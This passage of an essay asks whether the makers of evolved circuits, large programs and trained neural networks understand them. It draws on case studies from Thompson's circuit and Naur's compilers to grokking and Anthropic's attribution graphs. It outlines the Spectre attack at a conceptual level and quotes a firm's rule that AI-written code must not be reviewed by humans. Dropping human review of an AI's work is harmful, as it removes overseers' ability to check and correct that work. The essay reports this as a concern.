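In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel makes a similar division for the programs that scientists rely on. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing how the program ran on a particular occasion, with its actual hardware and data. A person has functional transparency for the square-root program if she knows that it averages R with X/R, and structural transparency if she also knows how each line contributes. Without run transparency,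 she may not know that the program can run for ever on a computer that rounds its numbers.

Creel argues that a person can have any of the three without the others. For example, cosmologists working on a survey of dark energy ran the same calculation in two standard software packages and found coding errors that their field had overlooked. They had known what the packages were supposed to calculate, but not that the code did something different. Cosmic rays can also change stored bits on balloon-borne telescopes during a flight, and nobody could detect the change by reading the program.

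She also rejects the philosopher Paul Humphreys's suggestion that slowing a computation down enough for a person to examine every step would make it transparent, because that person might still not see how the steps work together. Jonas and Kording's data illustrate her point. They had a record of every transistor at every moment, which is about as much run transparency as anyone could want, but their methods could not recover the algorithm from it.

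### A circuit that nobody designed

With the 6502, the analysts were looking for levels of description that its designers had built in. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes a circuit that makes it harder to believe that every working machine has a suitable level of description, planned or not, that a patient analyst will find.

Adrian Thompson, of the University of Sussex, used a chip whose parts, called cells, can be rewired from a computer. He used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, and a string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and which neighbours it took signals from. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz one, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves with a clock or an external component, but Thompson provided neither. Many people thought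 the task was impossible because the cells respond within a few nanoseconds, while each wave lasts about 100,000 times as long.

Thompson used a computer to evolve the circuit rather than designing it himself. The computer generated 50 random strings of bits, loaded each into the real chip, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored how far apart its average outputs for the tones were. It kept the best string and bred 49 new ones from the higher scorers, mixing pairs and changing two or three bits in each. The best of the random circuits gave 5 volts whatever it received. After 220 generations the leading circuit mostly copied its input, and by about generation 4,100 the output was perfect. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

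Thompson had the complete configuration, but he still had to find out which parts mattered. He fixed the outputs of as many cells as he could without spoiling the result, and found that the circuit needed only 32 of the 100. A few of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, but fixing one of them made the circuit work much worse. He suspected that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic effects. The circuit also worked reliably only within the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved. The output began to flicker when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he loaded the same 1,800 bits into a different corner of the chip, the score fell by about 7 per cent.

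A defender of premise 4 can correctly reply that Thompson did not have a complete blueprint. The same bits behaved differently in two places, and a complete description would have to include whatever differed between them. But this reply casts doubt on premise 2, the claim that the makers have a complete blueprint. For an ordinary digital chip, a diagram of the gates is nearly always complete enough, because engineers split the system into parts, restrict how the parts can affect each other, and usually use a clock to give every signal time to settle before anything uses it. These restrictions rule out most of the circuits the chip could form, including Thompson's. He wrote that designing his circuit on paper would require equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it.

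Thompson and Paul Layzell later analyzed the circuit more carefully in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). The input alternates between high and low voltage, and each high pulse lasts ten times as long for the lower tone as for the higher one. They found that the circuit becomes still within about 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the end, the output is correct for that pulse's length. They checked the power consumption, probed the internal loops and built a detector for very brief signals, but found no activity during the rest of the pulse. A computer simulation of the circuit could not tell the tones apart, and neither could a copy built from separate chips.

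They had more success explaining what happens after the pulse. One part of the circuit begins to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse was, and two other parts turn the oscillation into a steady output. This requires precise delays, and the unconnected cells all lie on or next to the signals' path, so they probably affect the timing. An early ancestor of the circuit, which simply oscillated at one of two frequencies, helped them work this out. They could not explain how the chip retains the length of the pulse, but their best guess was that a small electrical charge slowly builds up or drains away somewhere in the silicon.

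So an analyst can find parts with distinct jobs even in a circuit where nobody assigned those jobs. But this took years, and the step that does the timing had no explanation in terms of gates. Other evolved circuits have been hard to explain too. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that Layzell and Jon Bird evolved a set of oscillators and found in 2002 that later analysis often failed to explain even the ones that kept to the rules.

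Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation was still useful to an engineer. A circuit that has passed only short tests might misbehave after months of use. Without knowing how the circuit measures the pulse, they could show that this was very unlikely, because every high pulse returns all the gates to the same fixed state.

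## Do programmers understand the large programs they write?

Thompson's struggle to explain his circuit isn't surprising, since nobody designed it. But people wrote the large programs of the twentieth century line by line, and had a reason for most of the lines. The argument for complete understanding depends on some person or group having all these reasons in mind. Programmers began to doubt this in the 1960s, when even the biggest programs were small by present standards.

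### Programs that grow by patches

Minsky wrote his 1967 essay to attack the belief that people can program a computer only if they know exactly what it should do and how. One of his examples was a program by Warren Teitelman that solved the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and if the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, the missionaries there get eaten. The program tried various moves and preferred those that made progress. At first it let the cannibals eat people. Teitelman corrected this by typing in one piece of advice, to reject any position with missionaries on both banks and unequal numbers of missionaries and cannibals on the first bank.

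A programmer can add advice like this without knowing much about how the program measures progress. But the rule works only because the puzzle has as many missionaries as cannibals, a condition that isn't part of the rule. With four missionaries and three cannibals, it would reject a position with two missionaries and one cannibal on the first bank, although nobody on either bank is in danger. Minsky also pointed out that somebody might have changed a different part of the program so that it sometimes skips measuring progress, and then the cannibals could eat someone anyway. An outsider who saw this happen could either study the whole program and repair it properly, or guess the cause and add more advice.

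Adding advice is quicker, but after enough patches, Minsky wrote, the programmer loses track of the details, can no longer predict what will happen, and begins to hope instead of know. He thought this was already true of some big programs. He expected it to get worse with time-sharing, which let several people use one computer from separate consoles, because each of them would test the program on different examples and add advice independently. The program might improve without any of them understanding all of it, or it might get worse and perhaps nobody could fix it. He therefore objected to the claim that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, because a program written this way has no single programmer.

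Minsky was describing his experience and making a forecast, without measurements. He wanted to show that programs can do more than their authors have clearly thought out. Joseph Weizenbaum, his colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had written the early chatbot ELIZA, found the same facts alarming. He quoted Minsky's passage in a chapter on incomprehensible programs in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He had presented much of that chapter's argument four years earlier.

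Weizenbaum (1972), in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, was thinking of systems like the ones that selected targets in the Vietnam War. Teams of programmers built these systems over many years, and by the time anyone used them, most of the original programmers had left or moved on to other work. So when people began to rely on a system, no person or small team could understand how it worked inside. It made decisions by rules that nobody knew explicitly, and any substantial change to those rules was likely to stop the whole system from working.

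Weizenbaum did not think every big program was like this. Mathlab, a program that did applied mathematics, rested on explicit theories. Unless there was a programming error, a user who thought one of its results was wrong was disagreeing with mathematics she could look up. A patchwork of programming tricks had no such theory for her to dispute. When Weizenbaum's father settled arguments by saying "it is written", Weizenbaum could at least read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and decide that person was wrong.

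### Incomprehensible to whom?

In her MIT master's thesis, *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, Weizenbaum's student Ronni Rosenberg (1980) asked what people mean when they call a system incomprehensible. Most of the computer scientists she talked to had a favourite example, often a large operating system, the program that manages a computer's other programs. Rosenberg argued that whether a system is incomprehensible depends on who is using it, what for, and by what standard, not on the system alone. An airline's booking system might be clear to the clerks who use it every day but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it.

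Her best example of a huge system that people could understand was MACSYMA, which solved problems in calculus. Its users knew the mathematics, so they could understand the program well enough for their purposes without reading any of it. They could also catch its mistakes, for example by differentiating an integral it gave them to see whether they got the original function back. But knowing calculus would not help them find the faulty line of code. Rosenberg noted that when a fault is too hard or too expensive to remove, people often adapt to it.

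Rosenberg was most worried about trust. Few people have a week to check by hand what a computer did in minutes, so in practice they have to accept its output. She thought that they then go from relying on the system to trusting it without justification. Unjustified trust is a different problem from a lack of understanding, since people can have good grounds for trusting a machine they do not understand, such as a long record of correct results. She objected to trust without such grounds in systems whose mistakes could do lasting harm.

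Rosenberg also disagreed with Butler Lampson, a researcher at Xerox, who had said that the source text completely defines a computer system. She gave the example of the Bank of America, whose designers discovered, when they computerised its operations in the late 1960s, that no set of rules fully covered what the staff did. Employees had settled unusual cases informally, one at a time. The designers had to establish rules before they could write the program, and these rules changed how the bank treated its customers. Lampson may have been right about what the machine would do, but someone who had only the program could not tell which of its decisions the bank's staff would have thought wrong, and so could not fully explain why its outputs were right.

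### The theory in the programmers' heads

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur thought that even the best documents leave out the most important thing about a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he called it a theory, borrowing the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity in this sense if she can do it well and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can say which of the firm's pay rules each part deals with and why she wrote it that way. If the rules change, she can see how best to change the program. Naur held that building this theory is the real aim of programming and that the program's text is a by-product.

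One of his two cases concerned a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Group A had written a good one. Group B wanted a compiler for a slightly extended version of the same language, on a different computer, and decided to start from group A's work. They received the full program text with notes, extensive written discussion of the design, and a promise of personal advice. They then sent group A their plans for the extensions. For several of the major ones, they proposed patches that would have destroyed the power and simplicity of the design, instead of using facilities that the compiler already had and that its documentation discussed at length. Group A saw this immediately and suggested simple solutions that fitted the existing structure.

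Group B took the advice and got the compiler they wanted. Other programmers in their organisation then took it over without help from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions had made it useless.

Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines that monitored industrial production. The producer's programmers who diagnosed faults had worked on it full-time for years, starting while it was being designed. They relied almost entirely on the annotated program and what they already knew, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. The programmers who ran the system at customers' sites had the documentation and full guidance, but regularly got into difficulties because they had misunderstood the documentation. The producer's programmers could easily resolve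 these difficulties.

Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. A dead program may keep running and producing useful results. People notice that it is dead only when they need to change it and nobody can do so intelligently. He claimed that reviving the theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", and that it is usually better to throw the program away and have a new team start over.

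The cases don't support such a strong claim. Naur had seen them himself or heard about them from people directly involved, and neither was an experiment. Group B overlooked something that was in the documents, so they might have found it with more time or more experience of compilers. Naur argued more generally that to change a program well, one has to see how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that such resemblances can't be reduced to rules, just as the resemblance between two faces can't. Even if he was right, a reader might learn to see them from the documents, as a musician can learn to recognise a composer's style from scores. Naur also accepted that a new team might arrive at a different theory from the original one. That theory would work just as well for understanding the program if it fitted the text.

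The compiler case shows how little a blueprint helped one motivated and competent team. Group B could look up any line and trace any step. But there were many ways to add the extensions that would have made the compiler translate the new language correctly, and the blueprint did not show which of them suited the design.

### Understanding a system piece by piece

One reply is that nobody needs to keep a whole large program in mind, because people can understand it in layers. Weizenbaum accepted part of this. In a passage from his 1976 book, quoted on his granddaughter Natalie's blog, he wrote that we always understand things at a certain level. Everyone who makes change uses arithmetic, but few people know the axioms behind it. Similarly, programmers use ready-made pieces of program without thinking about how they work.

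Engineers make this possible by agreeing on interfaces. An interface specifies what one part of a system will do for the others and how they should request it. For example, a word processor sends the operating system a request to save a file under a certain name. Its programmers don't need to know whether the computer stores files on a spinning disk or in memory chips. If another team rewrites the code that handles the disk, the word processor should still work.

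Suppose a system of two million lines has 1,000 parts, and one page is enough to describe each part's interface. A programmer can know the 2,000 lines of her own part thoroughly and read the interface descriptions of the dozen parts it depends on. The chief designer can read all 1,000 pages in a few weeks and understand how the system fits together, even if she has never seen most of the code. Linux shows that this works on a large scale. It began in 1991 with about 10,000 lines and now has tens of millions, and thousands of people change it every year. Weizenbaum was therefore wrong if he thought all gigantic systems become impossible to change.

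Somebody has to know which part of a large program a new feature belongs in. Naur mentions a study of a large commercial system with 500 programmers, who tried to confine each change to particular blocks of the program. The study's author admitted that the programmers had implemented some decisions "in the wrong block".

Even if no engineer knows all the parts in detail, the engineers together may still understand the system. Suppose a customer complains about invoices dated 29 February. One employee traces the fault to a routine that counts days, another remembers why it counts them that way, and together they can explain the fault and say how to fix it. If understanding a system is the ability to explain it and say what would happen if things were different, a firm can understand a system that none of its employees understands alone.

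However, understanding also requires someone to grasp how the facts are connected. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported the thrusters' push in pound-seconds, while another read the figures as newton-seconds, as the written interface specified. This made the push seem about 4.45 times weaker than it was. Between them, the people involved had all the facts needed to explain the error, but it would be odd to say that the group understood what was happening to the spacecraft. A group seems to understand a system only if its members can combine what they know when a question comes up, and this does not help if nobody asks the question.

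### Spectre and Meltdown

In January 2018 several teams of researchers announced two flaws in processors that people had been using for years. Meltdown affected mainly Intel's processors, possibly including ones made as far back as 1995, and Spectre affected nearly all fast processors. Both let a program read data it should not have had access to, such as passwords.

Both depend on caches and speculative execution, two ways of making a processor faster. A cache is a small memory that keeps copies of recently used data, and a program can read from it many times faster than from main memory. In speculative execution, a processor predicts whether a condition will be true, usually from what happened before, and continues running the program before the condition has been checked. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results and goes back.

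Suppose that a program has a list of 16 numbers. When somebody asks for a position, it checks that the position is on the list, reads the number there, and looks up the entry with that number in a second table. In one form of Spectre, an attacker who can also read the second table proceeds like this:

1. She asks for valid positions many times, so the processor learns to guess that the check will succeed.
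2. She asks for a position far beyond the end of the list, where the memory contains a secret number, say 83.
3. Before the check is finished, the processor guesses that it will succeed, reads 83, and fetches entry 83 of the second table.
4. The check fails and the processor discards the results, but entry 83 is still in the cache.
5. She times how long it takes to read each entry of the second table. Entry 83 is the fastest, so the secret number is 83.

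Meltdown was more direct, because affected processors briefly let a program use data from the operating system's private memory before enforcing the rule against reading it.

The makers of these chips had complete designs. The published specifications defined the result of each instruction, and the processor gave the right results even after a wrong guess. The specifications did not cover how long each read should take or what a program might learn from the time. A designer, if asked, could probably have said at once what stays in the cache after a wrong guess. Security researchers had warned in 1995 that the caches in Intel's chips could leak information through timing, and by the mid-2000s cryptographers had used such leaks to recover secret keys. Yet for many years nobody publicly connected these leaks with what wrong guesses leave in the cache.

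This is a problem for the reply about layers. Programmers could ignore how a processor worked inside because its interface guaranteed correct results. But security also depended on timing, which the interface didn't specify, so a program could follow the specification perfectly and still leak secret data.

### Code that an AI wrote

In 2026 AI systems write most of the code at the leading AI laboratories and at some other software companies. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one of these other companies, using records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. The developers reached the target after ten months,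 when about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The company relied increasingly on automatic review.

| Share of pull requests with | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
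| an automatic review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month and approved about twice as many as before without saying anything.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they warn that these measures miss many defects and do not show how easy the code will be to maintain. The measures are even weaker evidence about understanding. A reviewer may have read a change carefully before approving it without comment, but programmers also learn about each other's code through review, and each change now gets less of it. By Naur's account, a program can keep working after everyone who understood it has gone, so we would expect a steady rate of reversals whether or not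 the developers still understand their programs.

Reviewers elsewhere report similar pressure. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that this pressure can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. In its survey, developers who used AI to help with reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. The study also quotes the instructions that the company StrongDM gives its AI agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

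A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence about what people learn when an AI writes their code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. One program had to print every passing second while other functions ran, and the other had to retrieve records and handle missing ones. Half the developers could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write both programs correctly if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors in code, read code, and explain the ideas behind the library.

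Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50 per cent for the group with AI and 67 per cent for the group without. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a lot of time writing questions to the chatbot. The developers who wrote the code themselves still missed a third of the marks on average, which is further evidence that making something is not enough to understand it.

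Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of everyone's screen and found six ways of using the chatbot.

| How developers used the chatbot | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code | 19.5 | 39% |
| Relied on it more and more | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 | 68% |
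| Had it write the code, then worked to understand it | 24 | 86% |

Only 26 people had the chatbot, so each of these groups was very small. The developers also chose how to use it, and those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The experimenters told everyone to work as fast as possible, and the quiz tested the ideas behind the library, not the programs the developers had just produced.

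Other experiments have found a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an AI assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In other trials with 1,222 participants, AI help made people do worse afterwards on their own, mainly if they had asked for solutions instead of hints. These comparisons have the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's, because people chose how to use the AI. But they suggest that a developer can understand AI-written code if she takes the time to ask about it, and a reviewer with twice as many changes to approve has less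 time to do so.

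## Do the makers of a trained neural network understand it?

A developer who takes over AI-written code can at least read the variable names and ask the reason for each line. The weights of a neural network are bare numbers, such as 0.0173 or −0.42, with no such reasons behind them. The network's makers wrote only the training procedure and the architecture, which fixes the number of layers and the arithmetic each one does. Both are ordinary programs, and the makers can understand them as well as other programs of that size.

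The premise that people made the machine therefore fits a trained network only in part. But premise 2, that the makers have a complete blueprint, is truer of a network than of almost anything else, because a network is pure arithmetic, unlike Thompson's evolved circuit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the makers can also change any number at any point in a run and repeat the experiment exactly. They are in the position of a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body.

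Knowing the value of every weight does little to help the makers understand the network. Some recent language models have trillions of weights. Reading a trillion of them at one per second, without sleeping, would take about 31,700 years, and the reader still would not have explained how the model works.

### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a much smaller network does its only task. It adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 113. The network is a transformer, the type that language models use. It has about 226,000 weights, which the same reader could get through in under three days.

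There are 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently just memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 rounds of training, it rather suddenly began to get the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

By then, the network was treating numbers as positions on circles:

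1. It places each input on five circles. On one of them, the number *a* lies at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that differs from circle to circle. The network stores this position as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*).
2. It combines the positions of *a* and *b* into the position of *a* + *b*, using two identities from school trigonometry:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
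   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)
3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which it gets from a third identity:
   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)
4. It adds up the scores from the five circles, and the answer with the highest total wins.

None of these steps subtracts 113, and none has to, because moving 113 places along any of the circles makes a whole number of turns and leads back to the same point. If *c* is the right answer, the angle in step 3 is zero or a whole number of turns, so the score is 1, the maximum for a cosine.

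One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfectly precise, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. This network uses circles with *k* equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the *k* = 14 circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than an answer that is 8 too high. The other circles widen the gap between their scores.

| Circle (*k*) | Score of the right answer | Score of an answer 8 too high |
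|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

(The table counts all circles equally, which the real network does only roughly.)

### The evidence for the circles

Someone could invent an explanation like this for any network that adds correctly, so Nanda and colleagues had to show that this one works that way. The network assigns 128 numbers to each input from 0 to 112. The researchers first broke down how these numbers vary across the inputs into regular waves. Arbitrary numbers would need waves of all 56 possible frequencies, but the network used six, and only five of them mattered in its later steps.

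Next they looked for the identities. In the part of the network that should calculate cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) for *k* = 14, they found 44.6 times cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) minus 43.6 times sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). The identity requires the two multipliers to be equal, and they nearly are. The other circles gave similar results. The network has 512 neurons, each of which adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function. Of these, 433 mostly followed a formula that involved a single circle.

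The researchers also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs made its errors much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its loss, the measure of error that training reduces, by 70 per cent. When they removed the five circles' signals from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, which is higher than the loss of about 4.73 from guessing evenly among the 113 answers.

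These deletions are much better evidence than the ones Jonas and Kording made on their games chip, where disabling a transistor showed only that some game needed it. Here the researchers had a formula that implied which parts the network could do without, and the network improved when they removed those parts. Unlike neuroscientists, they also knew exactly what the task was and which mathematics suits it.

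With the formula, a person can explain why the network correctly answers sums that were not in its training data. Nanda and colleagues also used it to explain the sudden improvement. They measured how much of the network's performance depended on the five frequencies, and found that the circles had been forming gradually from about round 1,400, while scores on new sums stayed poor. The training procedure penalised large weights. After about round 9,400, this penalty removed the memorised answers, which needed larger weights, and the scores jumped. Although the network's builders wrote all the training code, they could not have learned this from the code alone.

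The formula still leaves 5 per cent of the variation in the outputs unexplained, and 79 neurons don't fit the single-circle pattern well. Nanda and colleagues warned that the analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that their measures applied only to small networks on this one task.

### Same sums, different method

Later that year, for *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. They gave the name "Clock" to the method that Nanda and colleagues had found. One of their networks used it, but another used a method nobody had described before, which they named the "Pizza".

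An ordinary clock face can illustrate the difference. The Clock method adds the two angles. The Pizza method finds the point inside the face halfway between the two numbers. The midpoint of 3 and 5 lies on the line from 4 to 10, and so do the midpoints of 2 and 6 and of 8 and 12. All these pairs add up to 8 on a clock, so a midpoint anywhere on that line means the answer is 8. The lines for the different answers cut the face into slices.

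The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. With 59 evenly spaced numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but the midpoint of a nearly opposite pair is so close to the centre that it is hard to tell which slice it is in. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers left it only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent.

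Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to test which method each network used. The score of the right answer should shrink in the Pizza method, but not in the Clock method, as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. The scores shrank this way in one network but not in the other. When the researchers isolated a single circle in the network whose scores shrank, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in scores and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

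The two networks differed in design mainly in their attention step, which lets a transformer multiply information from different inputs together. This step was working in the Clock network but fixed in the Pizza network. As the researchers varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the method switched quite sharply from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect Pizzas side by side, and others used neither method.

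Someone who had read about the Clock and assumed that the Pizza network used it would have predicted the network's answers correctly but been wrong about how it computed them. So even a maker who can explain one network well has to check whether the explanation holds for the next one.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both kinds of network carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, though they differ in detail. If so, whether they work in the same way depends on the level of description, as it does for two programs that search a list differently.

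### Looking in the right terms

Networks can also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, and for some time these networks seemed much harder to understand. When researchers broke their numbers down into waves, they found nearly every frequency instead of a handful. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the analysis, which used waves suited to addition instead of the equivalent ones for multiplication.

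The idea is the same as in a slide rule, which multiplies by adding lengths. Modulo 7, the powers of 3, starting from 3 to the power 0, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then they repeat. So 6 is the third power and 4 is the fourth. Multiplying 6 by 4 means adding 3 and 4 to get 7, which becomes 1 after subtracting a full cycle of 6. The first power is 3, which is correct because 24 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. With the numbers in this order, the same weights showed a few clear frequencies, and the network turned out to multiply by adding on circles.

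An analyst who saw a dense jumble and concluded that the network had no readable method would have been wrong, because the jumble came from the waves she chose to describe it with. But an analyst can't tell in advance whether a better set of terms exists.

Circles also appear in networks that do much more than arithmetic. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that some language models represent numbers on several circles at once, even for ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same base-ten mechanism for sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This was unexpected because such models also have a separate circle with twelve positions for the months.

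### Features, circuits and attribution graphs

Researchers don't know beforehand which tasks the parts of a language model perform, so they look for features. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a feature as any interpretable property that neurons encode, such as the presence of a curve in a picture. A circuit consists of features and the weights that link them.

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes a network harder to understand than if each neuron encoded one feature. One explanation is that the network encodes features in combinations of neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together represent a cat, 1 and 3 a chair, and 2 and 3 bread. A thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs, so a network could represent far more concepts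 than it has neurons.

To find the combinations, researchers train a second network to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of patterns, using only a few at a time. They name each pattern by looking at which texts activate it, and they can test the name by turning the pattern up. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes how Anthropic did this with a pattern for the Golden Gate Bridge, and Claude mentioned the bridge in its answers no matter how irrelevant it was.

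By 2024 and 2025 much of the early excitement had faded. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapped the same model and got different features, and that many features were less specific than their names implied. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to God. When researchers used the maps for practical jobs such as detecting lies, simpler methods usually worked as well.

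An attribution graph shows how features combine to produce one particular answer. To make one, researchers first train a more readable, feature-based substitute for parts of the model. They run it on a prompt, calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the next word, and leave out contributions too small to matter. Then they suppress or add a feature in the original model to see whether the answer changes as the graph implies.

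In March 2025 Anthropic used this method to study how Claude writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude continued with a line that ended in "rabbit". The researchers found that features for possible rhyming words were active before Claude began the second line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end of that line. When they suppressed the feature for "rabbit", Claude wrote a line that ended in "habit".

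That is a real explanation, including of what would happen if something were different, but it covers only one couplet. Anthropic's researchers said at the time that their graphs gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for short, simple prompts, the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result. In O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen of Anthropic compares this work to biology. His team studies the model as one would study a mouse, rather than as one would normally analyse a program, by turning off a part and watching what the model stops doing.

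### Are the neurons readable after all?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. He had previously helped to spread the opposite view. A standard example in support of that view was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, a seemingly arbitrary mixture. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects pointed shapes. It also responds to foxes and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

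Zvi's *I Can See Everything* quotes another of Cammarata's examples. A neuron in a language model responded to the letters "pr", to some strings of scrambled-looking web code, and to some Bengali. When Cammarata decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found words containing "pr".

In 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, Cammarata could interpret only 1.7 per cent of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. He now judges that about 70 per cent of a random sample of 500 of those neurons have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent model, he estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, counting what raises a neuron's activation separately from what lowers it. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 per cent.

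Part of this rise comes from a change in what counts as readable, and Zvi warns against comparing the 1.7 per cent directly with the 90 per cent. Neel Nanda, who now leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, told Cammarata that his definition of a neuron with a single meaning was too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* also notes that Cammarata calls the audit of language models preliminary and that a technical paper was still to come.

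If the figures hold up, researchers will have a list of what most of a network's parts respond to. That would be a big improvement on the misleading tuning that Jonas and Kording found in their transistors, but it would still describe each part separately. In the addition network, the label "responds to numbers in a wave of frequency 14" would be correct for dozens of neurons, but it would not reveal that the network adds angles. Cammarata expects the explanations to support each other as the list fills up, like the entries in a crossword. Nanda objects that a neuron may do something else in combination with others. He suggested that a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it fires together with one for socks.

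### Networks that are easier to read, and machines that read them

Researchers can also train networks to be readable. In late 2025 OpenAI researchers described small language models in which training had forced nearly all the weights to zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to finish some Python code with the right closing quotation mark, single or double. The researchers found a simple circuit for this. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another tells the two types apart, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text, where the model has to produce the matching mark.

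A sparse network needs far more computation than an ordinary one of the same ability. Understanding how it closes quotation marks also may not explain how a company's main model does so, because they are different networks and, as the Clock and the Pizza suggest, could use different methods.

Another possibility is to have an AI read the weights. In 2026 Takehi and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, given a small network's weights as text, could name the game the network had learned to play. Astra also raised a small language model's score on a mathematics test from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent by editing 0.016 per cent of the model's weights.

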